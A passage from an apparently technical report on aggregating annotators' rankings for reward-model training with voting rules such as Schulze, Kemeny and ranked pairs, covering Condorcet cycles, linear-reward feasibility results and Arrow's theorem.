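Ranked pairs keeps the majorities with margins of 11, 9 and 7. It skips the majority for B over C, which would complete the cycle B→C→D→B, and then keeps the last two. Kemeny's rule gives the same order because any order must contradict at least one majority in that cycle, and the smallest has a margin of 5. The Schulze order contradicts majorities with a total margin of 9.

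Condorcet consistency therefore does not settle what to do inside a cycle. A developer who requires it could still train a model towards A or C, depending on which Condorcet-consistent rule they choose. On this profile A has the narrowest worst defeat, which is a good argument for ranking it first if only the winner matters. For a reward model that learns from the whole order, ranked pairs has the stronger case here, because the Schulze order contradicts three majorities, including the only one that ranked pairs contradicts.

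Kemeny's rule also has two advantages for rankings. If one order is best for two separate groups of annotators, it is best for the merged group, because the total margins it contradicts add up. The rule also satisfies local independence. If the last-ranked response is removed, the order of the rest is still best, because any better order would have improved the original ranking too. However, Kemeny's rule is not independent of clones, and it can require a lot of computation. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, which a computer can check quickly, but 20 have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

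With a fixed way of breaking ties, one run of ranked pairs is about as fast as the Schulze calculation. Finding every response that could win under some way of breaking ties is much harder, so Holliday and Pacuit had to limit their simulations of the rule.

Schulze cites random simulations in which minimax agreed with the Schulze method in almost 99 per cent of cases, but the exceptions can be serious. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which every margin is at least 3, and each of them beats a fourth response by 1. Minimax ranks the fourth response first because its worst defeat is the narrowest, even though it loses to all the others. The Schulze method ranks it last.

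Holliday and Pacuit object that the Schulze method compares responses indirectly. In the example, it puts A above C because of a path through B, even though a majority prefers C to A. Under Split Cycle, X defeats Y only if a majority directly prefers X to Y and X's margin over Y exceeds the strength of the strongest path from Y back to X. Under this rule, C defeats D, D defeats B, and A defeats B, but neither A nor C defeats the other.

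Holliday and Pacuit prove that Split Cycle's winners always include those of both Schulze and ranked pairs. Split Cycle produces more ties at the top, but unlike the other two methods, it satisfies stability for winners. This means that if A would win without B, and a majority prefers A to B, then A still wins after B joins. In their simulations with seven candidates, more than half of the profiles where the Schulze method eliminated a Split Cycle winner contained a case in which adding a candidate made another lose, even though a majority preferred the loser to the newcomer.

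A developer can also train on Split Cycle's result, even though it isn't a ranking. Its defeats never form a cycle, so some set of rewards can satisfy them all. For the four responses, the defeats require r(C) > r(D) > r(B) and r(A) > r(B), but leave A's position relative to C and D open. The Schulze and ranked-pairs orders both meet these requirements. A developer could impose only the defeats and let other data, such as judgments on similar prompts, determine the rest.

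### Voting rules as judges of AI systems

Researchers have also applied these rules to whole AI systems, treating each test as a voter that ranks the systems by their scores. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* tried nine rules, including Schulze, ranked pairs, Kemeny and Copeland. It argues against the usual Elo ratings, which rest on the same kind of model as Bradley–Terry, partly because clones distort them. In one example, A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent of the time, and A beats C 90 per cent of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63 per cent of the time.

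The largest comparison of the nine rules used eight game-playing agents and 54 Atari games. Every rule ranked Rainbow first. Rainbow was the Condorcet winner, so any Condorcet-consistent rule had to rank it first. Only A3C changed position relative to the other agents. It came second when the rule counted only first places, fifth under Borda and Copeland, and fourth under Schulze, ranked pairs and Kemeny, which all gave the same order. Since Copeland's order differed from theirs, the pairwise majorities must have contained a tie or a cycle, but it affected only neighbouring places in the middle of the ranking.

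The researchers found a similar pattern with 25 language models from 2023 on AgentBench's eight agent tasks. GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner and came first under every rule. These results are weak evidence about contested prompts, where there may be no Condorcet winner and the rules can differ more.

A third test measured how well rankings predict new results, using 31,049 games of the seven-player board game Diplomacy. The researchers ranked players from most of the games, then counted how many pairs of players finished the remaining games in the opposite order to their ranking. Copeland made the fewest errors, significantly fewer than Elo, while Borda made significantly more. Copeland was the only Condorcet-consistent rule tested. Schulze was not included, and its three-loop calculation would have needed about 150 trillion steps for the 52,958 players.

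## From a ranking to a trained reward

The tests on Atari games, AgentBench and Diplomacy ranked finished systems. A reward model also has to score responses that nobody has judged. A developer training one on Schulze rankings therefore has to turn each ranking into training data, decide how far apart the rewards should be, and fit one function to thousands of prompts.

### The procedure

For a single batch of prompts, the steps would be:

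1. Sample several responses to each prompt, for example eight.
2. Ask a panel of annotators to compare every pair of responses, or ask each annotator to rank them all.
3. Calculate the majority margins, adjusting them if some pairs received more judgments than others.
4. Compute the path strengths and the Schulze order.
5. Break the remaining ties, or leave the tied pairs out.
6. Turn the order into labelled pairs and fit a reward model to them.
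7. Train the policy on the rewards as usual.

The order A > C > D > B for the four responses judged by 25 annotators yields six labelled pairs, three of which contradict the majority's direct preference.

Step 6 can use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey of training methods, also lists the Plackett–Luce loss, which takes a whole ranking at once. If each response's reward can be set independently and there is a small penalty on large rewards, the Bradley–Terry loss reproduces any complete order, because it ranks responses by how many labelled pairs they win, as it does with majority labels.

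Ties need more care, because counting each one as half a win can teach the reward model an order that Schulze's own tie-breaking procedure never produces. In the earlier example, the Schulze method placed A above B and left C tied with both. Under this count, A has 1.5 wins, C has 1 and B has 0.5, so the reward model learns A > C > B.

Conitzer and colleagues proposed a general template they call reinforcement learning from collective human feedback. A jury ranks the responses to each prompt, a voting rule merges the rankings, and the rest of the training stays the same. They left the choice of voting rule open and ran no experiment. As of December 2026, no published training run appears to have used the Schulze method to merge the rankings.

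The closest working system is the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Each member of a small group, usually five people, writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts candidate group statements, a reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and a clone-independent voting rule picks the winner. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay about the system, gives the Schulze method as an example of such a rule.

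In 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The essay reports that the simulated election contributed more to people's endorsement than any other part of the system. That election combines predicted rankings with a voting rule, so the finding doesn't show how much the Schulze method itself added. The vote also takes place after the reward model has predicted the rankings. It selects one statement to show people, and the resulting order isn't used to train a reward.

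### The price of a complete tally

Eight responses form 28 pairs, so with 15 annotators per pair, a single prompt needs 420 labels. At that rate, the roughly 169,000 comparisons in the HH dataset would cover about 400 prompts. Fifteen annotators is also a small panel. If the population splits 55–45 on a pair, the panel's majority will pick the less preferred response about a third of the time. Panels of 101 would need 2,828 labels per prompt.

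Asking each annotator to rank all eight responses takes fewer comparisons than asking them to judge all 28 pairs. If software chooses each pair based on earlier answers, a person with consistent preferences can sort eight items with at most 16 comparisons. Fifteen annotators would then supply at most 240 labels instead of 420. But filling in the remaining pairs, at least 12 per annotator, requires assuming that each person's preferences are transitive, which hides any real inconsistency.

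A developer who only wants to know whether there is a Condorcet winner can save more labels. A knockout tournament among eight responses takes seven contests, and a Condorcet winner would win it. The tournament winner has faced three rivals, so four more contests show whether it also beats the other four. That makes 11 pairs, or 165 labels. The full Schulze order needs more, because any missing margin might belong to one of the strongest paths.

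*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compares ways of choosing which pairs to label. With a practically unlimited budget, a method based on Borda and Copeland scores gave better rankings than choosing pairs at random. For tight budgets, the paper recommends Swiss InfoGain, which aims to get the most information from each label. Labeling every pair is therefore hard to justify unless labels are cheap or the prompt is important.

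AI judges are a cheap source of preference labels. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) used Gemini-2.5-Flash to generate labels for training a model to predict how opinion divides on a pair of responses, because most datasets had too few judgments per pair. It collected 50,000 labels in each of two ways, ten for each of 5,000 prompts and one for each of 50,000. Using such labels in the Schulze method assumes that one model's answers vary in the same way as people's opinions. Ten labels from a model that always prefers the longer response would be unanimous even where people disagree.

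### Simulated annotators and voting principles

Predicting each annotator's choices can also reduce the cost. Conitzer and colleagues describe a model that takes a prompt, a response and a list of facts about an annotator, and predicts the rating that annotator would give. A developer could apply it to thousands of profiles representing the population and run the vote on the predicted ratings. Every simulated ballot would be a complete ranking, so the Schulze method's unanimity guarantee would hold for the predicted preferences.

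The Habermas Machine makes its predictions this way, using each person's written opinion. An earlier version, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), used a predictor trained on 10,434 pairs of rated statements. A complete tally takes 420 labels per prompt, so the same number of judgments would have covered about 25 prompts.

The saving depends on the prediction errors being small and unrelated. If the predictor overestimates how much everyone likes confident answers, adding simulated annotators makes a false majority look more certain. The predictor may also be less accurate for some groups. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* warns that language models may predict the preferences of people who write in non-standard English less accurately, which it compares to giving some voters a confusing ballot.

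The voters could also be principles instead of people. Conitzer and colleagues suggest this, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) builds its analysis on it. A human or AI judge would rank the responses separately for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. One judgment per principle on each of the 28 pairs makes 84 labels. This assumes that the chosen principles and their weights adequately represent what people want, so people would instead disagree about which principles to use.

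With so few voters, the Schulze method has few distinct margins to compare. With three equally weighted principles, every margin is 1 or 3. A path has strength 3 only if every link in it is unanimous, in which case all three principles rank its first response above its last. So if two responses belong to the same cycle, the method ranks one above the other only when all three principles do, and otherwise leaves them tied.

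When two principles have unequal weights, the heavier one alone decides every comparison. Moving a principle's weight from 49 to 51 per cent would therefore replace one principle's ranking with the other's. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that many applications would call for something between the two. Their objection is to majority consistency in general, and it applies fully to the Schulze method.

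### A ranking has no distances

A Schulze order specifies which of two responses should get the higher reward, but not by how much, and policy training depends on the size of that gap. Suppose the starting model writes four responses equally often, and training makes each response's probability proportional to e raised to its reward. All four sets of rewards below express the same ranking.

| Spacing | Rewards | Probability of the top response |
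|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 64% |
| One large step | 10, 1, 0.5, 0 | over 99.9% |
| Bradley–Terry fit to the order, λ = 0.1 | 2.29, 0.71, −0.71, −2.29 | 79% |
| Bradley–Terry fit to the order, λ = 0.01 | 4.54, 1.43, −1.43, −4.54 | 95% |

In the last two rows, λ is the strength of the penalty on large rewards. Here it determines how often users see the second-ranked response, which might be the one that a large minority wanted, though developers usually regard such a penalty as a technical setting for keeping training stable. The spacing is therefore a value choice, and annotators' rankings contain no information about it.

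A developer might try to get the distances between rewards from the vote shares by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes while requiring the rewards to follow the Schulze order. For the original nine annotators, that order was A > B > C, but the fit without this requirement gave A and B equal rewards. The constrained fit would therefore put A above B by exactly the minimum gap that the developer requires. For the five annotators whose Condorcet winner, A, loses to B under Borda, the unconstrained fit puts B above A, so the constrained fit again puts A ahead by only the minimum gap, which the developer still has to choose.

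The Schulze order also omits how closely annotators were divided on each prompt. If all 15 annotators prefer one response to another, it produces the same label as it would for an 8–7 split, and the policy learns to be equally decisive on both prompts. Keeping the individual votes in the training data may not prevent this. Zhang and colleagues found similar reward gaps for disputed and undisputed pairs, even when they trained on every annotator's label separately. A developer could instead shrink the gaps on closely divided prompts, but the size of a majority still would not measure how strongly anyone felt.

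### One function for every prompt

So far, each response's reward could be set separately. In practice, one set of parameters produces all the rewards, and changing one response's reward changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study this problem in a simple model called linear social choice. Each response has a fixed list of numbers, its features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Only the weights can change. They call a ranking feasible if some choice of weights produces it, and assume that every annotator's own ranking is feasible.

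Ordinary reward fitting satisfies unanimity when rewards are free, but it can fail in the linear model. A small version of their counterexample has three annotators and four responses:

- 2 annotators rank A > B > D > C
- 1 annotator ranks D > C > B > A

| Response | Features | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 0.86 |
| B | (1, 1) | 0.54 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (−0.02, 0.01) | −0.004 |

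Weights of 1 and 3 reproduce the first ranking, and weights of −1 and 0 reproduce the second. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss over all the votes gives weights of about 0.32 and 0.22. The fitted model scores C above D, although all three annotators prefer D. C and D have almost the same features, so their comparison has little effect on the loss. The disputed comparisons involve much larger feature differences, so they largely determine the weights.

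Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with a wide class of convex losses, including Bradley–Terry. The same losses also fail *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the reward to reproduce the majority order whenever that order is complete, free of cycles and feasible. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the published proof contains an incorrect set of weights, but that the theorem still holds once the weights are corrected.

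Training on Schulze labels would fix this example. The Schulze order, A > B > D > C, is feasible. Scaling up the weights 1 and 3 together brings the loss as close to zero as we like, whereas a reward that gets any labelled pair wrong has a loss of at least log 2 on that pair. The same argument works whenever the Schulze order is feasible and the weights can grow without limit.

In practice, training usually limits the weights, for example through weight decay, and the learned reward can then get even a feasible order wrong. Hollender and Kraiczy show this with a single voter and three responses. The voter's ranking is feasible, but two of the responses have similar features. When the weight vector must have a fixed length, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss favors the comparisons with large feature differences and reverses the close one. A Schulze order is in effect the ballot of one consistent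 voter, so training on it carries the same risk.

### What the majority-rule theorem covers

Ge and colleagues also prove that, in the linear model, every C1 rule that returns a feasible ranking fails unanimity. C1 rules, such as Copeland's rule, use only the direction of each majority.

The proof uses majorities that form a complete order no linear reward can produce, so any feasible ranking must reverse at least one of them. A C1 rule treats a majority of 51 per cent the same as one of 100 per cent. So whichever feasible ranking it returns, some set of annotators with the same majority directions would unanimously reject part of it.

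The theorem does not directly cover the Schulze method, because the method uses margins and can therefore identify a unanimous pair. But when majorities do not form a cycle, the Schulze order is the majority order, whatever the margins. If the fitting step receives only this order, it has no more information than a C1 rule, and the counterexample applies to the whole procedure. To avoid this, the developer has to pass the unanimous pairs to the fitting step and require the reward to preserve their order.

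Even then, the Schulze order may be unattainable. Take three annotators and four responses with these features:

| Response | Features |
|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) |
| B | (3, −2) |
| C | (−1, 3) |
| D | (−2, −1) |

The first annotator wants a high first feature and ranks B > A > C > D. The second wants a high second feature and ranks C > A > D > B. The third wants a low total and ranks D > A > B > C. All three annotators put A second, and A beats each rival 2 to 1, so it is the Condorcet winner and comes first in the Schulze order.

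No linear reward can put A alone in first place. A's features are the average of those of B, C and D, so its reward is the average of theirs, and at least one of them must score at least as high as A. In general, a linear reward cannot rank a response strictly first if its features are an average of its rivals' features. Compromise answers may well have such features, and they are often the ones that beat every rival in pairwise majority votes.

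The example uses only two features, whereas a language model's embedding has thousands. Nasipuri and colleagues observe that with more features than responses, and no special coincidences among the features, every order of one prompt's responses is feasible. But the same weights apply to every prompt, and each prompt with eight responses can add as many as seven independent differences between responses. An embedding with 4,096 dimensions can therefore guarantee arbitrary orders for at most 585 such prompts. Beyond that, some combinations of orders are impossible, though real preferences may have enough in common to fit anyway. The linear model also assumes a fixed embedding, but developers often train the embedding along with the weights.

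### Taking the nearest attainable order

To get a feasible ranking that respects unanimity, Ge and colleagues modify Copeland's rule. Their method, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, fills the ranking from the top:

1. List the responses by Copeland score.
2. Go down the list until a response can feasibly come first while every unanimous preference holds, and fix it there.
3. Do the same for second place, keeping the first place fixed, and continue to the bottom.

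Each check is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. It tests whether any weights put every required winner at least one point above the corresponding loser. Eight responses need at most 36 checks. The result satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. Any response that more than half of the annotators rank first also comes first in the result, and raising the winner on someone's ballot never makes it lose.

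Ge and colleagues describe the leximax step as a general tool for adapting voting rules to the linear model. A developer could therefore replace the list of Copeland scores with the Schulze order, after breaking its ties. The first three guarantees would carry over. The fourth should too, because raising a response on a ballot never lowers its Schulze position relative to any rival. Tie-breaking could interfere with this fourth guarantee, however.

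The combination would still not be Condorcet-consistent. In the example with the compromise answer, it would have to put B, C or D first and A second. It would also contradict any number of majorities lower in the ranking to keep one response in first place. A developer with thousands of prompts would also have to decide which prompt's top place to fix first.

Kemeny's rule adapts more simply, by choosing the feasible ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. But Ge and colleagues show that this version can violate unanimity, even though the original rule never does.

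### Richer reward models and more balanced data

Bradley–Terry training can violate unanimity even when the reward is more complex than a linear function. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the annotators linear but let the reward be a polynomial in the features. For any fixed degree d, they construct d(d + 1) + 2 responses (8 for degree 2, 112 for degree 10) on which Bradley–Terry training ranks one response above another that every voter prefers. Two features and three voters are enough. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, with limits on the size of the parameters.

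These theorems take a fixed reward model and construct responses on which it fails. A larger model could still help with a given dataset, because a polynomial of high enough degree could fit any one of these examples. The theorems also don't establish how often such failures occur. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the results extend to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but have not proved it.

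They also find conditions under which ordinary training of linear rewards satisfies unanimity. Each comparison is represented by the difference between the two responses' features, which has a direction and a length. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, and at least two voters differ, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, including preferences about pairs outside the data. The lengths can also vary if they follow the same bounded distribution in every direction and for every voter. But unanimity can fail when comparisons are longer in some directions than in others, even if they cover all directions evenly. Developers can rescale the differences before computing the loss, but covering the directions evenly may require reweighting the data or collecting more.

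Pairwise majority consistency fails even under these ideal conditions. Balanced data could therefore keep a developer from reversing unanimous preferences, but it would not make ordinary training follow the majority order, let alone the Schulze order.

### Allowing some slack

Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as given and add an adjustment, called slack, to each response. A response's reward is the weighted sum of its features plus its slack. If the majority preferences form cycles, the linear program first drops enough of them to break every cycle, without dropping any unanimous ones. It then finds the smallest total slack for which the rewards respect every unanimous preference and every remaining majority preference.

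The slack exists only for responses in the dataset, so only the linear part can score new ones. A second program therefore also penalises the linear part for each required comparison it gets wrong.

The team tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, in which groups of five people ranked four statements. Each trial combined 500 such elections, or 2,000 statements, each represented by 768 features. The test used only the linear part of each reward.

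| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majorities reversed | All required comparisons reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Least slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Slack plus penalty for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The second program took about 12 minutes, compared with 50 minutes for the Bradley–Terry fit. The difference in errors is large, but the test favours the new programs because they optimise for the comparisons it counts, whereas the Bradley–Terry model is fitted to all the individual votes. The results show that a linear reward can match most majorities across hundreds of prompts at once. They measure agreement with the comparisons used for fitting, so they are not evidence that the rewards predict preferences between new responses.

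A developer could adapt this method by using the Schulze order to choose which majorities to drop. Nasipuri and colleagues suggest making that choice by sorting the responses by their defeats. When every annotator ranks every response, the Schulze order never contradicts a unanimous preference. The scale problem would remain, because the programs only require a minimum gap between rewards, which the team set at 0.00001. The developer would have to choose a larger scale before using the rewards to train a policy.

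### Losses that imitate voting rules

All these methods count the votes before fitting the reward. An and colleagues instead design losses that process one vote at a time, as ordinary training does. Let Δ be the reward of the first response minus that of the second, and let y be +1 if the annotator prefers the first and −1 otherwise. Their two losses are

soft Copeland: −y · tanh(β(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)) + (λ/2)Δ²

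soft Kemeny: σ(−yΔ/τ).

Here σ is the logistic function, and τ and β control how sharply the loss changes when Δ crosses zero. As τ shrinks, the soft Kemeny loss approaches 1 for each vote that disagrees with the rewards and 0 for each vote that agrees. The total therefore approaches the number of disagreeing votes, which Kemeny's rule minimises.

The name of the other loss is misleading. When β is large, its first term is close to −1 for each vote the rewards agree with and +1 for each vote they contradict. Summed over the votes on a pair, this term gives the majority margin, negative if the rewards agree with the majority and positive if they do not. Minimising the total over all pairs therefore means contradicting the smallest total margin, which is Kemeny's rule again. On the four responses judged by 25 annotators, both losses favour C > D > A > B in this limit, whereas Copeland's rule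 leaves C and D tied. An and colleagues prove that their loss approaches Copeland counting, but the wins in their proof are those according to the fitted rewards, not the annotators.

Neither loss is convex, so the first theorem of Ge and colleagues doesn't apply. But training may end far from the optimum, and An and colleagues make no claims about whether training will reach it. Their experiments use synthetic preferences and don't train a language model. Their summary table also lists the linear version of Kemeny's rule as satisfying unanimity, which contradicts the result of Ge and colleagues.

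Kemeny's rule suits this approach because its objective is a sum over individual votes. The Schulze method has no such sum. A vote for A over B can change the order of C and D if the link from A to B is the weakest on a path between C and D, which depends on the margins of the other pairs. A developer who wants a Schulze order therefore needs every pair's margin for a prompt, measured or predicted, before training on that prompt.

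## Arrow's theorem, premise by premise

Votes on A and B can affect how the Schulze method orders C and D. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a rule can avoid such dependence only by giving up another property most people would want. His theorem covers every rule that turns individual rankings into a collective ranking, including any procedure that turns annotators' rankings into an ordering by reward.

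### Five conditions that no rule meets

Suppose that a finite number of annotators rank the same responses, with ties allowed, and that there are at least three responses. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), no rule meets all five of these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible profile |
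| Collective ordering | The result is complete and transitive, though it may contain ties |
| Unanimity | If every annotator prefers X to Y, X ranks above Y |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | The collective order of X and Y depends only on how the annotators order X and Y |
| No dictator | No annotator's strict preferences always become the collective ones |

IIA is a condition on pairs of profiles. If each annotator ranks X and Y in the same order in both profiles, the rule must also rank them in the same order in both, even if the annotators' rankings of other responses differ between the profiles.

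With two responses, majority voting meets all five conditions, and IIA holds trivially because there is no third response. With three or more, some common practices meet the first four conditions by failing the fifth, non-dictatorship. When one annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, as in Ouyang et al., that annotator is the dictator for that prompt.

### A proof that finds the dictator

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives a proof that requires only keeping careful track of rankings. It assumes that a rule meets the first four conditions, then identifies an annotator who must be a dictator.

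**Step 1.** Suppose every annotator ranks B either first or last, in any mixture. Then the collective ranking must also put B first or last. If it did not, some response A would be at least as high as B, and B at least as high as some other response C. Now let every annotator move C above A. Since B is at one end of every annotator's ranking, they can do this without changing how they order A and B or B and C. By IIA, the collective ranking still puts A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, so by transitivity A is at least as high as C. But every annotator now prefers C to A, so unanimity puts C above A, a contradiction.

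**Step 2: one annotator moves B from bottom to top.** Suppose every annotator ranks B last, so by unanimity B is last collectively. The annotators then move B from last to first in their own rankings, one at a time. Once they have all done so, B is first collectively. One annotator's move must therefore be the first to lift B off the bottom of the collective ranking, and by step 1 it takes B straight to the top. We call this annotator the pivot, and the profiles just before and after the move "before" and "after".

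**Step 3: the pivot decides every pair that excludes B.** Take two other responses, A and C. Starting from "after", let the pivot move A above B, so that the pivot ranks A > B > C. Let everyone else order A and C however they like, without moving B. All the annotators now order A and B as in "before", when the rule ranked B last, so the rule puts A above B. They order B and C as in "after", when the rule ranked B first, so the rule puts B above C. By transitivity, it puts A above C. This holds however the other annotators order A and C, so by IIA the rule puts A above C whenever the pivot does.

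**Step 4: the pivot decides the pairs that include B.** Repeating the argument with C in the role of B gives an annotator who decides every pair that excludes C, including A and B. Only the pivot's ranking changed between "before" and "after", yet the collective order of A and B changed, so this annotator must be the pivot. The same holds for any other response paired with B, so the pivot is a dictator.

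Step 3 has a familiar profile hidden in it. With three annotators and a rule that follows majorities when there is no cycle, the pivot is the second annotator, and the others can choose their rankings so that the profile becomes:

- annotator 1 ranks B > C > A
- annotator 2 ranks A > B > C
- annotator 3 ranks C > A > B

This is a Condorcet cycle in which every majority is 2 to 1. A rule that obeyed IIA would have to keep A above B and B above C, and so put A above C, even though annotators 1 and 3 both prefer C to A. The Schulze method leaves all three responses tied. This violates IIA, because the method put A above B in the "before" rankings and no annotator's preference between A and B has changed since.

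### The condition that the Schulze method breaks

The Schulze method works on every profile, and it satisfies unanimity when every annotator ranks every response. With three or more annotators it has no dictator, since a response that all but one of them rank first will come first whatever the remaining annotator prefers. Ties can make the basic method fail the ordering condition, but Schulze's proposed tie-breaking procedure fixes this. If a developer sets the procedure's random draws in advance, the resulting rule meets every condition except IIA.

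With the original nine annotators, the Schulze method violates independence of irrelevant alternatives without any ties. Four rank A > B > C, three rank B > C > A and two rank C > A > B, and the Schulze order is A > B > C. If the developer deletes B, the order becomes C > A because five of the nine prefer C to A, even though no annotator has changed their preferences.

Strictly speaking, IIA concerns changes in preferences, while deleting a response changes the list being ranked. Arrow blurred this distinction by illustrating IIA with a candidate who dies after the vote. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, connects the two by treating an absent candidate as one whom every voter ranks last. If all nine annotators move B to the bottom of their rankings, C beats A by 5 to 4, both beat B by 9 to 0, and the Schulze order is C > A > B. Every annotator still orders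 A and C as before, so this reversal violates IIA in the strict sense.

Any rule that follows the majority when only two responses are in contention also violates IIA on these nine rankings. With B at the bottom of every ranking, such a rule puts C above A, so IIA would require C above A in the original profile too. By the same reasoning, IIA would require A above B and B above C, which completes the cycle. Ranked pairs, Kemeny's rule and the Borda count are all rules of this kind, although they do not all give the same order here.

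For the 25 annotators and four responses, the Schulze order was A > C > D > B, and deleting B, the last-placed response, made it C > D > A. A much smaller change can reorder A, C and D in the same way without deleting B. Eight of the annotators rank D > A > B > C. If two of them swap B and C, B's margin over C falls from 5 to 1. A's only path to C runs through that link, so that path's strength also falls to 1, while C's path back to A still has strength 3. The new order is C > D > A > B, so A falls from first to third because two of the 25 annotators changed how they rank B against C.

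### Where the dependence goes in training

A trained reward model scores each response separately. r(A) and r(C) stay the same whether or not the policy also writes B, so adding B never reverses their order. The dependence on B comes from the training data, specifically from which responses the developer sampled for comparison.

Suppose two developers hire the same nine annotators. One samples responses A, B and C and trains on A > B > C, while the other samples only A and C and trains on C > A. Their reward models will disagree about A and C, and a user who tests the models won't be able to tell that including B caused the disagreement.

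A single dataset can also contain both labels. For example, 100 similar prompts might have the same three kinds of answer and the same pattern of preferences. If B is sampled for 70 of them, 70 per cent of the Schulze labels for A against C will favour A, even though 56 per cent of the annotators prefer C. The reward model would learn how often a language model wrote B as if that were a preference between A and C. That frequency can change if the developer gathers new comparisons during training, as the policy changes.

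### Restricting what annotators can prefer

Arrow's first condition requires a rule to return a result for every possible profile. If some profiles never occur, a rule may meet the other four conditions on the profiles that do occur.

The best-known case is *single-peaked* preferences. The responses lie along a line, and each annotator has a favourite point and likes responses less the further they lie from it in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority preferences then form a complete order, with the median voter's favourite at the top.

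When three responses differ only in length and preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks the medium one last, so anyone who prefers short to medium must rank long last. If a majority prefers short to medium, the same majority therefore prefers short to long, which rules out a cycle of short over medium, medium over long and long over short. The same argument with short and long swapped rules out the opposite cycle.

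On such profiles with odd panels, the Schulze order is the majority order, so it satisfies IIA as well as the other conditions. With an even panel, ties may not be transitive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter ranks C > A > B and another B > C > A, which are both single-peaked along the line B, C, A. A ties with B and B ties with C, but both voters prefer C to A. Adding a fixed "phantom" ranking that is single-peaked along the same line makes the number of rankings odd and restores transitivity.

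A small deviation does little harm. If only 2 per cent of annotators rank the medium response last, a cycle is possible, but at least one of its majorities must be below 52 per cent.

It is more doubtful that human values fit on a line. Most people in the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues were near the middle of each value dimension, but the researchers had chosen the responses to bring out those dimensions. Ordinary responses to a bereaved user differ in faith, length and warmth, and annotators who weigh these differently may rank any of the responses last. Each response comes last for at least one of the nine annotators, so no arrangement of the responses along a line makes all the annotators' preferences single-peaked.

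The restriction also has to hold for every set of three responses, since a single unrestricted set can allow a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes makes people's preferences fit a common line more closely. That may help a group working with the Habermas Machine, but most annotators work alone.

### Weakening independence

Conitzer and colleagues conclude from decades of work on Arrow's theorem that, in general, avoiding dictators, oligarchies and people with vetoes requires replacing IIA with one of several weaker forms.

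The Schulze method satisfies a weaker independence condition, under which removing a response from outside the Smith set never changes the order inside it. Kemeny's rule satisfies local independence, which covers removing the first- or last-ranked response. Neither condition prevents the reversal among the nine annotators, because B is in the Smith set and ranks second.

Maskin weakens IIA to allow for strength of preference. His modified condition requires the collective order of X and Y to be the same in two profiles only if each annotator orders them the same way in both and places the same number of other responses between them. He reasons that an annotator who ranks X > Z > Y probably sees a bigger difference between X and Y than one who ranks X > Y > Z. For example, if an annotator's utilities for three responses were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the expected gap would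 be 1/2 between first and third place and 1/4 between adjacent places.

In Maskin's example, 45 per cent of voters rank X > Z > Y and 55 per cent rank Y > X > Z. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, the Borda count gives X 245 points and Y 210 per 100 voters. If the first group moves Z to the bottom, Y gains 45 points and overtakes X. Every voter still ranks X and Y in the same order, so the reversal violates IIA. Maskin's condition permits it because the first group no longer ranks Z between X and Y.

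He proves that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that meets this condition as well as an unrestricted domain, equal treatment of voters, equal treatment of candidates, responsiveness to extra support, and a mild consistency requirement. The consistency requirement is that if separate groups of voters all arrive at the same strict ranking, its top candidate stays first when the groups merge.

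Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends it to finite numbers of voters by adding a requirement that small changes in voters' preferences do not affect the result too much. The mild consistency requirement is also essential. Maskin credits Gendler with a rule for three candidates that meets every other requirement but is not the Borda count. Gendler's *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) studies the same weakening of IIA.

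The Schulze method fails even Maskin's condition. Suppose the three annotators who rank B > C > A change to C > A > B. B is still between A and C for the same annotators as before, so Maskin's condition requires the order of A and C to stay the same. But C now beats both A and B by 5 to 4, and the Schulze method moves C from below A to above A.

This gives developers a principled defence of ordinary reward fitting, which ranks responses by Borda score, but Borda violates Condorcet consistency and independence of clones. Maskin's inference about preference strength also assumes that someone who knows nothing about the alternatives could not tell them apart in advance. Sampled responses often violate that assumption. If a language model writes five paraphrases of B, an annotator who ranks B between A and C will probably put five or six responses between them, and that gap reflects the sampling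 more than how strongly the annotator prefers A to C.

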